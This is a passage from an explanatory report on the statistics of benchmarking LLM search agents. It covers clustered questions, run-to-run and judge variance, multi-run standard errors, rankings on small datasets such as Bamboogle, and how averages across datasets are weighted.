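This problem is more serious in HuskyQA, whose questions combine pairs from sets of ten facts, so each fact can appear in up to nine questions. An agent that can't find the area of Texas could get all nine wrong. The 292 test questions therefore provide less evidence than 292 independent questions would.

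Ordinary evaluation software often ignores these complications. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons, and notes that the statistical methods it uses are all decades old.

### When the same agent gets a different score

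A score can also change when the same agent answers the same questions again. This run-to-run variation has several sources, and measuring each one requires a different kind of repetition.

| Source of variation | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Random word choices by the model | Run the same agent again |
| Changing search results | Run it again on another day |
| Inconsistent verdicts from an LLM judge | Mark the same saved answers again |
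| Randomness in training | Train the agent again with a different seed |

Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when choosing each word. Kim and colleagues set it to 0 for Husky's trained models, but to 0.3 for the general model that rewrites tool outputs. They also fixed the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, at 42. A fixed seed can help others repeat a run, but that run still gives only one of many possible results.

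Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical runs, because small numerical differences in the software and hardware can change a word in the model's output. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. For each agent and temperature setting, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation.

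In one example, two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". Their first searches differed, and only the second run solved the task. Question answering agents can diverge in the same way, although their runs are often much shorter.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) removed parts of a medical system that run after it ranks the possible diagnoses, so the removals could not affect the ranking. The share of 624 patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 points, because each test generated the ranking again. A reader who didn't know how the system worked could easily have attributed the change to the missing part.

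Judges also add variation to scores. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, repeated whole runs three times and found standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points for two models. Judging the same trajectories three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Three repeats give only rough estimates, but rerunning the judge apparently changes scores about as much as rerunning the agent.

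Running one trained agent repeatedly doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. Zhao and colleagues compared four methods of training search agents and report one agent for each setting. With a Qwen2.5 model, Search-R1's average ranged from 39.5% to 44.9% when only the training batch size changed, with no consistent trend. Some of that variation may be due to chance, and repeating the training with several seeds would show how much.

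### Why four runs are not four times as many questions

Zhao and colleagues ran each agent four times on every question and averaged the exact-match scores, a measure they call mean@4. This makes the score more stable, but the questions remain the same. With $K$ runs, Miller's formula for the variance of a score is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_q + \frac{V_a}{K}\right).$$

Here $V_q$ measures how much the agent's chance of success varies between questions, and $V_a$ measures how much its result varies across repeated runs of the same question. Running each question more times shrinks only the $V_a$ term.

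In Miller's example, the questions' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so $V_q = 1/12$ and $V_a = 1/6$. Running each question four times halves the variance, and further runs can reduce it by at most two thirds in total. With that spread, the standard error on Bamboogle would fall from 4.5 points with one run to 3.2 with four, and never below 2.6. Treating the four runs as 500 separate questions would understate the standard error at 2.2 points, which is below that limit.

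Researchers can use the same reasoning to plan a test. With 198 questions and one run per agent, a paired comparison under similar assumptions has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 13 points. With ten runs per agent, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. (Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5, but the calculation uses a variance of 1/9 where the stated assumptions give 1/12.) Husky's leads of 4 and 5 points on 200 questions were well below the difference that a single run per agent was likely to detect.

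Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that if single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures apply to a fixed set of tasks and don't show how many runs would establish the same improvement on new tasks. *DRNoise* likewise states that its standard deviations over three runs describe variability on its fixed 100 tasks. GPT-5.4's standard deviation was 1.7 points at a score of 81.7%, while a single run with that score on 100 tasks has a sampling error of about 3.9 points.

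### Rankings on small benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues' results show that Bamboogle scores can be unsteady even when averaged over four runs. They tested one GiGPO agent with limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 search turns. The agent used only about 1.6 turns on average, so the four tests should have been almost repeats of one another. Its scores on 1,000 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA stayed within 0.4 points of one another, but its Bamboogle scores ranged from 50.2% to 52.8%.

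The training methods also ranked differently on Bamboogle. On HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, with 1,000 questions each, Search-R1 came first and GiGPO third. On Bamboogle, GiGPO came first, 5 points ahead of Search-R1. With only 125 questions, that gap is too small to show whether GiGPO is better at handwritten questions like Bamboogle's.

Kim and colleagues take two small gaps as a sign that specialised training helps slightly. A planner trained only on knowledge questions scored 55.2% on Bamboogle, against 54.4% for Husky's usual planner, and 1.4 points higher on HotpotQA. The Bamboogle gap is one question, and the HotpotQA gap is smaller than its unpaired standard error of about 2.1 points.

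Comparing many systems also makes it more likely that some differences will appear significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that $K$ models form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and that testing each pair separately requires a correction. Kim and colleagues' table of mixed-tool results has nine systems, or 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce nearly two "significant" differences per dataset on average.

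Small tests can still detect larger differences. Liu and colleagues averaged five runs on 725 questions from four datasets. Their extra reward for good searching raised the average score by 4.0, 4.2 and 2.0 points for three model sizes. Under assumptions like Miller's, the paired standard error of each gain would be about 1.5 points. The two larger gains probably count, at least for the agents they trained, but the 2-point gain doesn't on its own.

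### Averages over several datasets

An average over datasets can weight every question equally or every dataset equally. Zhao and colleagues weight by question, so Bamboogle, with 125 of their 4,125 questions, counts for 3% of the average. Liu and colleagues weight by dataset. If Zhao and colleagues did the same, Bamboogle would count for 20%, and each of its questions would count eight times as much as a question from any of the other four sets.

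The choice can determine which agent ranks higher. Zhao and colleagues trained two Search-R1 agents on different corpora after removing the questions with missing evidence. One scored 51.0% on Bamboogle and the other 44.4%, but their scores on the larger sets were close.

| Average exact match (%) | Agent with 51.0% on Bamboogle | Agent with 44.4% on Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| Every question equal | 45.8 | 46.1 |
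| Every dataset equal | 46.7 | 45.8 |

Weighting every dataset equally makes sense if each one tests a different ability, but the smallest dataset then adds the most noise to the average. If one dataset has 125 questions, four have 1,000 each, and scores vary about as much between questions in all five, the smallest would contribute two thirds of the average's sampling variance.

One dataset can also strongly affect an average when the scores on it differ widely. Without TabMWP, for example, Husky's average lead over FireAct on the datasets that only Husky trained on falls from 22 points to 16.

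An average is even harder to interpret when it mixes metrics. Ten points of exact match on FinQA are not equivalent to ten points of accuracy on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions. Changing how one dataset is marked can also change the average. If an LLM judge scores an agent 15 to 27 points higher than exact match does, using the judge on one of five equally weighted datasets raises the average by three to five points. Reporting a separate score for each dataset, with the metric, the number of questions and the standard error of each difference, avoids these problems.
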